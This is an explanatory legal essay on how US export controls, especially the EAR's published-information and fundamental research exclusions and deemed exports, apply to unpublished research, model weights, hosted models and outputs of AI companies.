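# Whether unpublished AI lab research can use the fundamental research exclusion in US export controls

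## How US export rules came to cover knowledge and to exempt open research

US export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. Sharing a file or a formula, or even having a conversation, can require a government licence, just as exporting a machine tool can. This can apply even within the United States if the recipient is a foreigner. Two exclusions keep most science out of this system. One covers information that is already public. The other covers the results of fundamental research, which is roughly research that its authors are free to publish and intend to publish. The second exclusion came out of an argument about universities. The companies that build the most capable AI models do research that resembles university science in many ways, but they keep much of it secret, so the exclusion may not apply to them.

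Suppose a researcher from India works at an AI company in San Francisco on a temporary work visa. At her desk, she reads an internal document on the company's network that describes a training method the company will never publish. Has the company exported something to India?

US export rules can cover a piece of knowledge without requiring a licence to share it, and most of the difficulty about AI research comes from this distinction. It became a practical matter in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order on two models made by Anthropic, a leading AI developer, applied for a time to the company's own foreign staff.

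### When reading a document is an export

The most relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and "dual-use" goods, software and technology. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR, which cover both a machine for making computer chips and the instructions for building one. The State Department runs a separate system for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which covers defence articles and related "technical data", such as the blueprints of a missile. The two systems rest on different statutes and developed over decades with little coordination. They often use different words for the same thing or the same word for different things, as BIS complained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*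 (2016). A method for training a commercial model would ordinarily fall under the EAR.

In these rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for certain related activities such as installation and repair. The information can take any form, including a drawing, a table, a manual or a spoken explanation. An engineer who tells a visitor over lunch how to get a production step to work has conveyed technology. Because "item" includes software as well as physical goods, a document on how to train a model can count as information necessary for development.

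Technology is "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations) when it falls under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this jurisdiction covers every item located in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere, apart from a list of exclusions. BIS warns in the same document that being subject to the EAR is different from needing a licence, which is required only where another part of the regulations says so. For example, an office chair in an Ohio warehouse is subject to the EAR, but its owner can ship it to most of the world without a licence.

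The rules treat knowledge as transferred when it is "released". This happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes either on in speech or writing. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The researcher in San Francisco may be able to open the document, but there is no release until she does. More than one person can be responsible for a release. Someone who uses a password to access technology causes the release and needs any authorisation that an export would need, even if they do not know the material is controlled. A company that hands out a password, knowing that an unauthorised release will follow, needs the same authorisation as it would to hand over the technology itself.

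The recipient has to be a "foreign person", which for individuals means anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person, such as a refugee or someone with political asylum. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* list tourists, students, scholars, businesspeople, airline crews and diplomats as examples. The Indian researcher on a work visa is a foreign person. She stops being one on the day she receives a green card, even though her nationality, job and knowledge haven't changed.

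When someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person there, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a "deemed export". The rule covers source code, the program text that people write, but not object code, the version that a machine runs. If the training document contains technology subject to the EAR, the company has exported it to India. If the researcher had taken permanent residency in Canada after leaving India, the export would have gone to Canada. A release to an Iranian who later became a French citizen would be treated as an export to France.

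BIS had followed the most-recent-country rule for years before writing it into the regulations in 2016. Some commenters complained that it is hard to work out what "permanent residency" means in another country's immigration system. BIS agreed but put off addressing the problem. The ITAR are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or holds permanent residency. A release to the French citizen from Iran would therefore also count as an export to Iran.

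### The argument over university science

Read literally, these rules would make an ordinary American physics department a regular exporter, because half the audience at a seminar may be foreign persons who have come to hear unpublished results. The rules do not work this way because of a dispute in the last years of the Cold War.

In 1976, the Defense Science Board's Bucy report started a debate in Washington about restricting scientific communication, according to a 1985 Physics Today editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*. The fear was that the Soviet bloc was collecting American research for military use. In 1982, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel accepted that a great deal of US technology had reached the Soviet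 Union, but found that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to this transfer.

President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which the White House issued on 21 September 1985. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguished this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results companies and governments ordinarily restrict. The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control of federally funded research, agencies were to use classification,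 and to decide on it before awarding the grant.

The White House justified the policy partly on security grounds. It argued that American strength depended on leadership in science, and that this leadership depended on the free exchange of ideas. Controls that stifled this exchange would therefore weaken the country they were meant to protect. The White House (1985) repeated the point when it announced the policy a few days later, citing "widespread concern" that efforts to keep technology from adversaries could restrain open science.

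Scientists had fought for the policy and mostly welcomed it. But the directive barred restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which left room for export controls because they rest on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported the relief on campuses but warned of a loophole in the directive and in the memorandum sent with it to Cabinet officers.

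The directive offers AI companies little direct help because it concerns federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research. Its premise that open university research is a strategic advantage is also "under pressure", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), chiefly because of China and its state-directed programmes for recruiting scientists. The firm thinks stricter export controls could follow. However, the Defense Department reaffirmed its commitment to NSDD-189 in 2025, according to COGR, an association of research universities.

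### Companies were never shut out

Universities came to regard the exemption as theirs. COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), a handout for a session on export controls, describes the directive as an exclusion for "university-based" research. The regulations were broader. From 1996 until 2016, section 734.8 of the EAR contained separate rules for universities, federal laboratories and businesses.

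The business paragraph in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule treated company research as fundamental "at such time and to the extent that" the researchers were free to make the results public, without restriction or delay for proprietary or national security reasons. "At such time" meant that a result's status could change. A finding might be subject to the EAR in March, while the company was still deciding whether to allow publication, and no longer subject to it in June, after the company had agreed. "To the extent that" meant that only part of a project might qualify, such as a publishable theorem but not a secret production recipe. The company rule also covered anyone who did not work for a university, a federal laboratory or a business.

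A company could still review a paper before publication without the research losing its exemption, if the sole purpose was to catch proprietary information that the company had given the researchers, or to protect patent rights with only a temporary delay. This allowance did not cover review to decide whether the new results themselves should stay secret.

The regulations included an appendix of official questions and answers that showed how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the rules. In one answer, BIS said that the type of institution doing the research does not matter in principle, since industry does fundamental research too. BIS applied different presumptions to universities, companies and federal laboratories, but it identified fundamental research by "the intent and freedom to publish".

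Another BIS answer resembles the case of the researcher in San Francisco. A scientist in the central basic-research laboratory of an industrial corporation works on high-powered lasers and must submit results for review before publishing them. He would like to compare results with a colleague from Vietnam who is coming to the United States. BIS answered that he probably needs a licence, unless the review exists solely to protect patents or information that the company supplied. In the next question, the company has cleared all the results for publication, but he has not yet published them. BIS answered that the information is then not subject to the EAR and he can talk freely.

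The laser scientist's field, employer and visitor are the same in both answers, and in both the results are unpublished. The answers differ only in whether the company had cleared the results for publication. An AI company that has decided never to publish a training method is in the same position as the company in the first answer, since it will not give that clearance. The parallel is incomplete, however, because the answer that the scientist would "probably" need a licence makes sense if high-powered laser technology is of a kind that requires one for Vietnam, as the question seems to assume. The answer does not imply that every industrial secret requires a licence.

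### The 2016 rewrite

BIS replaced these provisions in a rule that took effect on 1 September 2016, as part of a wider effort to align the definitions in the EAR and the ITAR. The rule removed the paragraphs for universities and companies, along with the appendix, but BIS did not intend to exclude companies from the exemption. It had proposed to remove every reference to the "locus" of research unless the locus affected the legal result. Five commenters supported an exemption that applied regardless of where people did the work, and BIS kept the single structure.

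Eleven commenters wanted the regulations to keep stating that university research is presumptively fundamental. BIS replied that the presumption still existed but did not affect the status of any technology, because research is outside the EAR if, and only if, it meets the criteria, whoever does it. BIS moved the presumption to its website, noting that facts can rebut it. Companies face the same test but have no such presumption.

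BIS also replaced the directive's wording with a shorter definition. It first proposed the phrase "non-proprietary research", but twenty commenters objected, mostly because they found it vague. Under the final version, research does not qualify if the researchers have agreed, on proprietary or national security grounds, to any restrictions. BIS dropped the references to basic and applied research because it thought they only added terms to dispute. Under the current section, the main test is whether the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so. The ITAR kept the older style of definition, as Berkeley Lab's side-by-side comparison shows.

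Some of the smaller changes made in 2016 affect AI companies more than anyone could have foreseen. BIS added software to the exemption after 32 commenters objected to its absence. Some of them pointed out that researchers may write up a finding in computer language as well as in English. BIS also added mathematics. It dropped a proposed condition that publication happen without delay, because papers can be late for many innocent reasons. The old paragraph on company research had contained such a condition, so the new rule was more favorable to business on this point.

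Thirty commenters opposed removing the questions and answers from the regulations, some because they thought guidance on a website would carry less weight. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that none of them had identified a rule missing from the new text. Its replacement guidance of September 2016 repeats much of the old material, including the answer that someone who sends a paper to a foreign journal needs no licence, whatever institution the research came from. The old examples of the lasers and the visitor from Vietnam are therefore still a fair guide to how the agency thinks, though they are no longer part of the law.

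Two remarks in BIS's explanation of the 2016 rule, however, support broader controls. One commenter had argued, in the spirit of NSDD-189, that classification was the only permissible way to restrict government-funded research. BIS said this was incorrect because it can also control unclassified technology. In a passage about descriptions of technical systems, BIS also wrote that whether the owner would readily share a piece of technology with competitors is "a fairly reliable test" of whether it is subject to the EAR. Few AI companies would share an unpublished training method with a rival, so by that test most such methods are subject to the EAR.

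### The order of questions

Whether the export rules cover a piece of research is only the first of several questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official guide, *Steps for Using the EAR*, has 29 numbered steps, many of which concern paperwork or goods made abroad. For unpublished research in the United States, the steps can be reduced to four questions.

1. Is the information excluded? If it is already public, or comes from fundamental research and its authors intend to publish it, the EAR do not apply and the inquiry normally ends. The training document fails on both counts, because the company has decided to keep it.

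2. Is it on a control list? The Commerce Control List assigns a control number (ECCN) to each kind of item that it names, together with the reasons for control. A chart then shows which reasons lead to a licence requirement for which countries. Technology that is subject to the EAR but has no entry of its own falls into a residual class called EAR99, and the chart does not apply to it. Companies do this sorting themselves. They can ask BIS for a ruling, and a company that classifies its technology wrongly still needs any licence that the correct classification requires.

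3. Does another power require a licence? Some prohibitions apply to everything subject to the EAR, listed or not. They concern embargoed countries, forbidden end uses and end users, and orders that BIS has issued. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models belongs here, since a model needs no entry on the control list for the government to reach it this way.

4. Who receives it? For a deemed export the destination is the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so one document may require a licence for one member of a team and not for another. Where the rules do require a licence, one of the standing exceptions may still remove the need to apply.

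In practice, people work on the second and fourth questions together, because an entry on the list restricts exports to only some countries. The answer to the fourth can also make the other questions unnecessary. If the researcher's colleague at the next desk has a green card and reads the same document, no export occurs, however secret the method is.

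## When information counts as published

The San Francisco company's training document is not public, because it is on an internal network. But AI developers also release papers, safety reports and sometimes whole models, and many people use models they cannot download. Whether the EAR cover any of this depends first on section 734.7, the rule on published information.

### The test and the routes

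Unclassified technology or software is published, and so outside the EAR, once it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. Only government secrets are classified, so a company's own "confidential" stamp doesn't make information classified.

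The rule lists five routes to publication, introduced by "such as", so others are possible:

- subscriptions that any individual can obtain or buy
- libraries and other collections open to the public
- unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or similar event that the interested public can generally attend
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on a website open to the public
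- submission of a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to certain people, with the intention that it will become public if accepted.

In its 2016 answers to common questions, the Bureau of Industry and Security read these routes fairly generously. A library that controls entry to prevent theft is still open to the public. An invitation-only conference can also be open if the organisers select attendees by competence from all technically qualified people, but they must let attendees take notes. What visitors see on a factory tour may also count as published, provided that competitors can attend. But a doctoral thesis isn't published if the university library doesn't have it readily available.

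BIS doesn't regard copyright as a restriction on dissemination. If it did, almost no modern book in a library would count as published.

It is less clear whether information sold at a high price counts as published. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a set of questions and answers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed from the regulations in 2016, included an example of a consultancy that sold handbooks on building chip factories for about $15,000 each, against a publishing cost of perhaps $500. BIS answered that the handbooks were subject to the EAR because their price exceeded the cost of reproduction and distribution. The current text sets no such limit. However, BIS said the new definition has the same scope as the old one, and it still expects fees for open conferences to be reasonably related to costs. An AI developer that sold a technical report to anyone willing to pay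 a very high price could rely on the current wording, but not with complete confidence.

Publishing does not itself require a licence. The EAR exclude technology that the transaction itself makes public, so a company could post a secret method online without asking BIS, even if it would have needed permission to send the same file privately to a foreign customer. One commenter on the proposal for the 2016 rule called internet posting a "loophole", because the website might be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time for the posting to stay up, and another warned of intentional abuse. BIS still confirmed that information published this way is not subject to the EAR.

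### Drafts on their way to publication

The manuscript route covers some of the sharing that usually happens before research is published. An author can send a draft to people in the United States or abroad if they are co-authors, editors, reviewers, organisers of open conferences, or researchers conducting fundamental research. BIS added the last group in 2016.

The material counts as published at the moment of submission, when hardly anyone can read it. This depends on the author's intention that it will become public if accepted, so a later rejection presumably doesn't turn the submission into an unlicensed export. Suppose an AI company sends a new algorithm to a university group in Toronto that does open research, as part of a paper the company means to publish. The transfer is outside the EAR. If the company sends the group the same algorithm as a trade secret, it can't use this exclusion.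 Intention to publish also matters for the separate fundamental research exclusion, and it can be harder to show when a company reviews papers before publication.

### Public information that stays under control

Encryption software with the control number 5D002 is one of two classes of information that remain subject to the EAR even after publication. Publicly available object code, the version that a machine runs, is exempt if the matching source code meets criteria set elsewhere in the regulations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a printed book containing encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk is.

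The other class is files that are ready to go into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to produce a firearm, or its frame or receiver. These files remain subject to the EAR even when someone posts them online. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* (2024), which gives the rule as of 1 January 2024, applied this exception only to firearms under control number 0A501. An amendment of 30 April 2024 added 0A506, 0A507 and 0A509. The rest of the section read the same in August 2026.

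BIS can therefore control public information, but it has done so by writing a rule for a particular class of files. Both exceptions concern files that a computer or machine tool can use directly, rather than explanations for people to read. Model weights, the learned numbers that make an AI model work, are also such files. Neither exception covers them today, but BIS would have a precedent if it wanted to control published weights.

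It might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

### Papers and system cards

A paper on a public website is published, whether a university or a company wrote it. But only the information it discloses is outside the EAR. BIS applies this principle to patents, which are outside the EAR "to the extent" that they reveal information. BIS also applies it when researchers leave sensitive details out of a paper, and only those details become subject to the EAR.

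Suppose a company publishes a paper on a cheaper way to train a model, with the central equation and a graph of the savings. The paper leaves out how the company filtered the data and which settings stop the training run from collapsing, so most of the method's practical value may remain secret. The company's engineers can discuss the equation with anyone. But if one of them tells an Indian researcher at the next desk which settings to use, she receives unpublished technology.

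The Bureau of Industry and Security makes equally fine distinctions between technologies when it classifies hardware. In one of its examples, a company adapts a civil aircraft switch for a military aircraft. The know-how common to both switches keeps its civil classification, and only the extra know-how needed for the military version falls under the stricter entry. A published method can be separated from its unpublished refinements in the same way, although the two may be hard to tell apart in a working laboratory.

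System cards disclose less of this know-how. Developers issue these reports alongside a model, usually to describe its abilities, test results and safeguards. A card that gives results without the training method publishes only the results. Much of that information may never have been "technology", because BIS doesn't count information about an item's basic function or purpose, and it thinks a specification limited to size, weight and performance requirements probably falls outside the definition too. A rival who reads that a model solved 60% of a set of programming problems learns what the model can do, but not how to build one.

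### Weights that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models release the weights publicly, so anyone can download and modify them. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). A copy of Kimi K3 on a server in Virginia is not subject to the EAR, although items in the United States ordinarily are, because the weights are freely available on the open internet. An American company can therefore share the file with an employee of any nationality without considering deemed exports.

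The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted published weights even when it was trying to control model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but stated that BIS would not require a licence for open-weight models, "consistent with its general practice". WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explained that the new control entry, 4E091, applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and excluded weights published within the meaning of section 734.7(a). BIS rescinded the framework in May 2025, but the general definition of "published" comes from an earlier rule, issued in 2016.

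BIS's reasons were partly practical. It judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*). The word "currently" suggests that BIS could change its mind. If it did, it would need to write an exception similar to those for encryption and firearms, because published weights are outside its jurisdiction under section 734.7 as it stands.

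Political pressure for such a step has grown. In July 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive US exports. A listing would restrict what Americans could send to those companies, but the companies' published weights would still be on the internet. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

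Releasing a model's weights doesn't publish the method that produced them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations appendix, a compiled program counted as public if its source code was public, since anyone could compile it. But releasing only the compiled program doesn't make the source code public. Similarly, a developer can release a model while keeping its data, training code and failed experiments secret, and those remain unpublished.

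Restrictive licences make the status of weights harder to judge. If a licence forbids the use of a model in weapons work but lets anyone pass on copies, the weights are probably published, because the licence limits use and not dissemination. Weights are less clearly published if the licence forbids redistribution. The developer could argue that such a licence only repeats the limits copyright already places on a library book, and BIS doesn't count copyright as a restriction. But a contract that binds every recipient not to share the file looks much more like a confidentiality agreement, and it restricts further dissemination on its face. BIS's 2016 answers cover copyright but not contract terms of this sort. WilmerHale wrote that "many" open-weight models would escape the 2025 control, and licences that forbid redistribution are a reason not to assume that all would.

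Model weights probably still count as published if a developer asks for a name and email address before the download, as long as everyone who fills in the form gets the file. A developer that turns some applicants away has a weaker claim to have made the weights available to the public.

### Leaks and private sharing

If someone stole the San Francisco training document and posted it on a public forum, section 734.7, read literally, might apply, because it doesn't specify who has to make the information available. In explaining the patent rule, BIS said that controls can't restrict access to information that any person can obtain from the public record, which supports this reading. Breaking an agreement doesn't in itself prevent publication either, since BIS has said that researchers may export a conference paper even if its release breaks an agreement with their government sponsor, though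 they remain answerable for the breach.

A commenter on the proposed rule pointed out that the definition of "published" did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. In its 2016 reply, the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed and added that other laws and regulations deal with such cases, but it did not settle whether leaked information counts as published. Laws against theft may punish the person who posted a document, but they don't establish whether the company's staff can now discuss it freely with foreign colleagues. A cautious company would keep treating the document as unpublished, and would certainly do so for anything the leak left out.

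If an AI company gives a technical report to three cloud providers under a confidentiality agreement, the report is clearly not published, because the public can't get it and the recipients can't pass it on. Sharing it with another hundred partners on the same terms would not change that.

The Bureau of Industry and Security considered a company that wants to share proprietary information with a university group that includes a Chinese scientist. If the agreement lets the university publish the information freely, the EAR do not apply to the sharing. If the parties have agreed not to publish, the company must classify the information, discuss the nationalities of the people who will see it, and obtain any licence it needs before sharing it. The same small group receives the information in both cases, so the different treatment comes from the freedom to publish.

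### Does wide use make a hosted model public?

Most people use the leading closed models over the internet, while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals access to two such models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, suggested that section 734.7, which it described as an exception for widely disseminated software, gave Anthropic "a plausible out".

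This argument is weak because wide use of software does not make it published. Billions of people have used search engines whose ranking code remains secret. The same Harvard essay explains that Fable users send prompts and receive answers without ever seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. The public can use a service that runs the software, but cannot further disseminate the software itself because it has never had the files.

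The subscription route covers subscriptions that give people the published information itself, as a newspaper subscription does. A defender of the essay might point to this route because a paid AI account can look like a subscription that anyone may buy, but subscribers to a hosted model only get answers from it.

The essay also compares section 734.7 with the exemption for "informational materials" in US sanctions law, but acknowledges that Congress wrote that limit into the sanctions statute and that the EAR have no equivalent. Its better argument for Anthropic concerns whether there was an export at all, which is a separate question from publication. If users never receive the model, the government has trouble showing that remote access exports it, even though the same fact undermines the claim that the model was published.

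### Answers written for one person

The model's answers do reach the user, so they need separate treatment. Most are of no interest to BIS, but some may contain technology, and tests suggest that public models can produce export-controlled information. Khawam and Schnabel's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* (Just Security) gives three reasons why a model's answer often won't qualify as published.

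Models can produce information that has never been published, either by combining scattered public facts into detailed guidance or by going beyond those facts. The legal definitions also have specific requirements, which not all training data will meet. This matters more under the ITAR, the State Department's rules for weapons, because their "public domain" exclusion depends on particular channels such as bookshops and libraries. Information posted on a website might count as published under the EAR but not qualify as public domain under the ITAR.

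Their remaining reason, the most important one for the EAR, is that an answer to a prompt goes to a particular recipient, which is not distribution to an unlimited audience. The user may be free to pass it on, but the public hasn't received it. A model also differs from a library, which holds documents that exist before a reader asks for them. Anyone can ask the model the same question, but it composes its answer on request and may write a different one for the next person. If the user posts the answer on an open website, the argument for treating it as published becomes much stronger.

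These reasons don't apply to an answer that only repeats public information. In its old guidance, BIS said that information available in a public library stayed outside the EAR even when people paid a substantial fee to get it through an electronic service. Someone in Delhi who asks a chatbot to explain a published training method is in much the same position. But if an employee asks her company's internal model to explain an unpublished method, the explanation is no more public than the documents it draws on.

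## When a company's research counts as fundamental

Under section 734.8, unpublished information can be outside the EAR if it comes from fundamental research. The exclusion is broad where it applies. In one of its 2016 answers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that a scientist needs no licence to share results with an Iranian expert if they came from fundamental research, even in a field where technology needs a licence for every country except Canada. In another, BIS says that a professor can probably tell a visiting Chinese scientist about unpublished work on composite materials, but advises the professor to assume that someone will later debrief the visitor about anything of military value.

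If the San Francisco company's training document qualified, its Indian researcher could read it without the company having to consider the EAR. That depends on three short paragraphs and five notes that BIS wrote in 2016. BIS's online copy, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, had the same wording in January 2025. BIS amended this part of the regulations again in November 2026, but the changes summarised in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) concern chips, data centres and the formal end of the 2025 AI diffusion framework.

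### What the text requires

Under paragraph (a), technology or software is outside the EAR if it "arises during, or results from, fundamental research and is intended to be published". The words "arises during" seem to cover findings and also by-products, such as a failed experiment or a debugging tool. Physical objects never qualify. In an example from BIS, a British and an American university can freely discuss their joint work on the Marburg virus, but they need a licence to send virus samples to Britain.

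Paragraph (c) sets two conditions for research in science, engineering or mathematics to count as fundamental. The results must be ones that "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community", and the researchers must have agreed to no proprietary or national security restrictions.

It is unclear whether "ordinarily" refers to the practice of a whole field, such as machine learning, or of a narrower kind of work, such as training commercial models. BIS wrote that the "type of research" identifies fundamental research, which suggests that the field's practice matters, but added "particularly the intent and freedom to publish it", which suggests that the intent and freedom of the people doing the work matter. The older official answers in the Code of Federal Regulations relied on "the actual and intended openness of research results". In 2016, they were replaced by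 a test of whether the results are ordinarily published. The newer wording is slightly more favorable to a secretive company in an open field, but BIS said that it did not intend to change the scope of the exclusion.

Under paragraph (b), information counts as intended to be published "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish" it without restriction. A method that an employer has forbidden a researcher to disclose does not meet this test, even if she wants to publish it.

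BIS seems to expect a company to intend to publish its research, although a literal reading of paragraph (b) might make freedom to publish enough. In its old answer about the corporate laser scientist, BIS asked only whether the company had left him free to release his results, but the 2016 version adds "and you intend to publish it". BIS's rule on sensitive details left out of a paper also fits an intent requirement, because it applies even when the author was free to include them.

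According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, research intended for publication counts as fundamental even if no journal ever accepts it. Publication also does not have to be quick. An author can take two years to finish a draft and still be free to publish, but if her employer imposes a two-year embargo, she is not free to publish until it ends.

### The decision to keep results secret

The most important sentence for AI companies is in a note to paragraph (a). Under the note, once "a researcher, institution or company" decides to restrict research results, the information becomes subject to the EAR if it is otherwise within their scope. This condition rarely helps an American laboratory, since nearly all technology and software located in the United States is within that scope. The note affects only whether the information is subject to the EAR, and does not create a licence requirement.

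According to BIS, it makes no difference who decided to withhold the results, and the reason may not matter much either. Paragraph (c) mentions only proprietary and national security reasons, but the note isn't limited to those. Suppose an AI company publishes a paper on whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and leaves out the most dangerous laboratory details that the model produced. If those details are technology, they are now subject to the EAR, even though the company withheld them out of caution.

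Neither the regulations nor BIS's answers define a "decision". The clearest case is when a manager reads a draft and refuses to let the authors publish it. If she only tells them to remove a table of training settings, the decision covers the table.

A standing policy can determine whether researchers are free to publish before their research begins. If a company's rules make all its pre-training methods trade secrets, the researchers are never free to publish them, even if no manager refuses permission. Results covered by such a policy probably never qualify for the exclusion.

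An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement has, on a literal reading, accepted a proprietary restriction on everything she discovers at work. That would leave almost no fundamental research in industry, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) plainly thinks there is some. Its *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items* refers to research in "university or commercial laboratories" that escapes the EAR because it is fundamental. The answers about the laser scientist suggest that the agreement restricts the employee's results only until the company clears them, which would leave room for fundamental research in industry.

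Universities treat a right to forbid publication as a restriction even if nobody has used it. According to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*, a university loses the exclusion if it accepts a contract clause that lets a sponsor approve publications or bars foreign persons from taking part. Berkeley Lab applies a similar test. An employment contract that lets a company keep any result secret gives the company much the same power as a sponsor that can approve publications.

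Often nobody decides whether to publish a piece of research. Researchers at an AI company might run 200 small experiments in a month and record the results in an internal log that no one considers publishing. The company has not decided to restrict the log, so the note may not apply. But the exclusion requires an intention to publish, and not deciding to withhold results is different from intending to publish them.

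University scientists also leave some research unpublished, but they are usually free to publish it, and they have BIS's presumption in their favour. Company employees who need permission to publish have neither advantage, so their unpublished research is less likely to count as fundamental.

### When the status changes, and for how much

BIS says that a decision to restrict results creates no licence requirement for exports already made, though it may create one for later exports.

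Suppose an AI team plans to publish a new way of scheduling a training run, and is free to do so. In January, one member explains it to a colleague from India. In March, the company realises how much money the method saves and decides to keep it secret. The January conversation remains lawful. Explaining the method to a colleague from Brazil in April would be a deemed export, so the company would have to check whether it needs a licence.

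This protection does little for a company that always meant to keep the method secret. A company claiming it needs evidence that in January it intended to publish, such as a project plan that named a conference or a written permission to publish. If nobody wrote the plan down, the March decision to keep the method secret may cast doubt on whether there was one.

A company that withholds part of its research usually loses the exclusion only for that part, as when researchers leave sensitive details out of a paper. BIS's guidance could be read more broadly, because it lists "proprietary research" as not fundamental without limiting the effect to the withheld part. Under the guidance, research also isn't fundamental if a company restricts publication of the methods. On the broader reading, a company that publishes its results but hides its methods loses the exclusion for both. The narrower reading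 is more convincing, because paragraph (b) applies "to the extent" that researchers are free to publish. The published results would be outside the EAR under either reading.

### Which reviews are harmless

Most companies check papers before releasing them. Section 734.8 allows three kinds of review without treating the results as restricted.

- A review can protect patent rights, if this is its only purpose and it causes no more than a temporary delay.
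- A sponsor can check, again as the only purpose, that the authors have not accidentally disclosed proprietary information that the sponsor gave them.
- Federal agencies and federally funded research centres can use their own appropriate systems for controlling what their scientists release.

An AI company cannot use the allowance for federal laboratories, but it can probably use the one for sponsors, even when the authors are its own employees, because BIS applied the same idea to the laser scientist and the information his company had provided.

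That allowance covers only what the company supplied, which is hard to separate from new results in a laboratory where each project builds on the last. If one team invents a better optimiser, a program that adjusts a model during training, the optimiser is a new result. Six months later, it may be part of the software that the company gives to another team. The company can then remove it from the second team's paper without affecting the status of that team's own findings. But the optimiser has been subject to the EAR since the company decided to keep it secret, and possibly from the start.

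None of the allowances covers a competitive review, in which a company considers whether publishing would help a rival. In almost exactly this case, BIS said that research no longer qualifies as fundamental if a corporate sponsor will consider whether to hold the new results as trade secrets, even if the sponsor would need the researcher's voluntary cooperation to keep them secret. A review for both patent and competitive concerns also falls outside the allowances, because patents are not its only purpose.

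BIS is less clear about when the review takes effect. In one answer, the EAR apply to information "for which publication is restricted" as a result of the review, which suggests that the information stays excluded until the company refuses to let it be published. In the laser answer, however, the information is subject to the EAR if the review is meant to let the company withhold it. The laser answer fits the text better, since researchers who are waiting for permission are not yet free to publish. If so, every result at such a company is subject to the EAR until the company clears it. The exclusion would then not cover most conversations between colleagues about their research, because these happen while the work is still going on.

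In 2016, BIS softened its advice to the laser scientist from saying that he probably needs a licence to saying that he may need one. This keeps the status of the information separate from whether he needs a licence.

BIS wrote these allowances for patents and trade secrets, and none of them covers the newer practice of safety review, in which a company checks whether a paper would help criminals. If the authors are free to ignore the reviewers' advice, there is no restriction. If the reviewers can block publication, the results are probably subject to the EAR until the reviewers approve them. A company could argue that public safety is neither a proprietary nor a national security reason to restrict publication. That argument might satisfy paragraph (c), but paragraph (b) requires freedom to publish "without restriction" of any kind.

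A company may have a stronger claim to the exclusion if it asks the government to review the paper. Under another note, research that its authors voluntarily submit to US government review still counts as intended for publication when they release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. No equivalent note covers review by a company's own safety committee.

Government-funded research also gets more lenient treatment. BIS considered a contract that gives the Defense Department ninety days to review papers and a veto over foreign staff. The EAR do not restrict exports that comply with those controls, but a researcher who breaks them cannot rely on the exclusion. The EAR also require that researchers be free to publish once they have satisfied the controls. Berkeley Lab and Chattanooga, by contrast, say that citizenship limits rule out the exclusion. They may be taking a cautious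 view because the State Department's weapons rules are stricter on this point.

### Getting the exclusion back

Under a note to paragraph (b), results that researchers had agreed to restrict qualify as fundamental research "once all such restrictions have expired or have been removed". If an AI company keeps a method secret for a year and then allows the team to publish it, the team can discuss it with foreign colleagues from that day, before the paper appears. Because all restrictions must be gone, a method developed in a partnership does not qualify if one partner permits publication but the other still objects.

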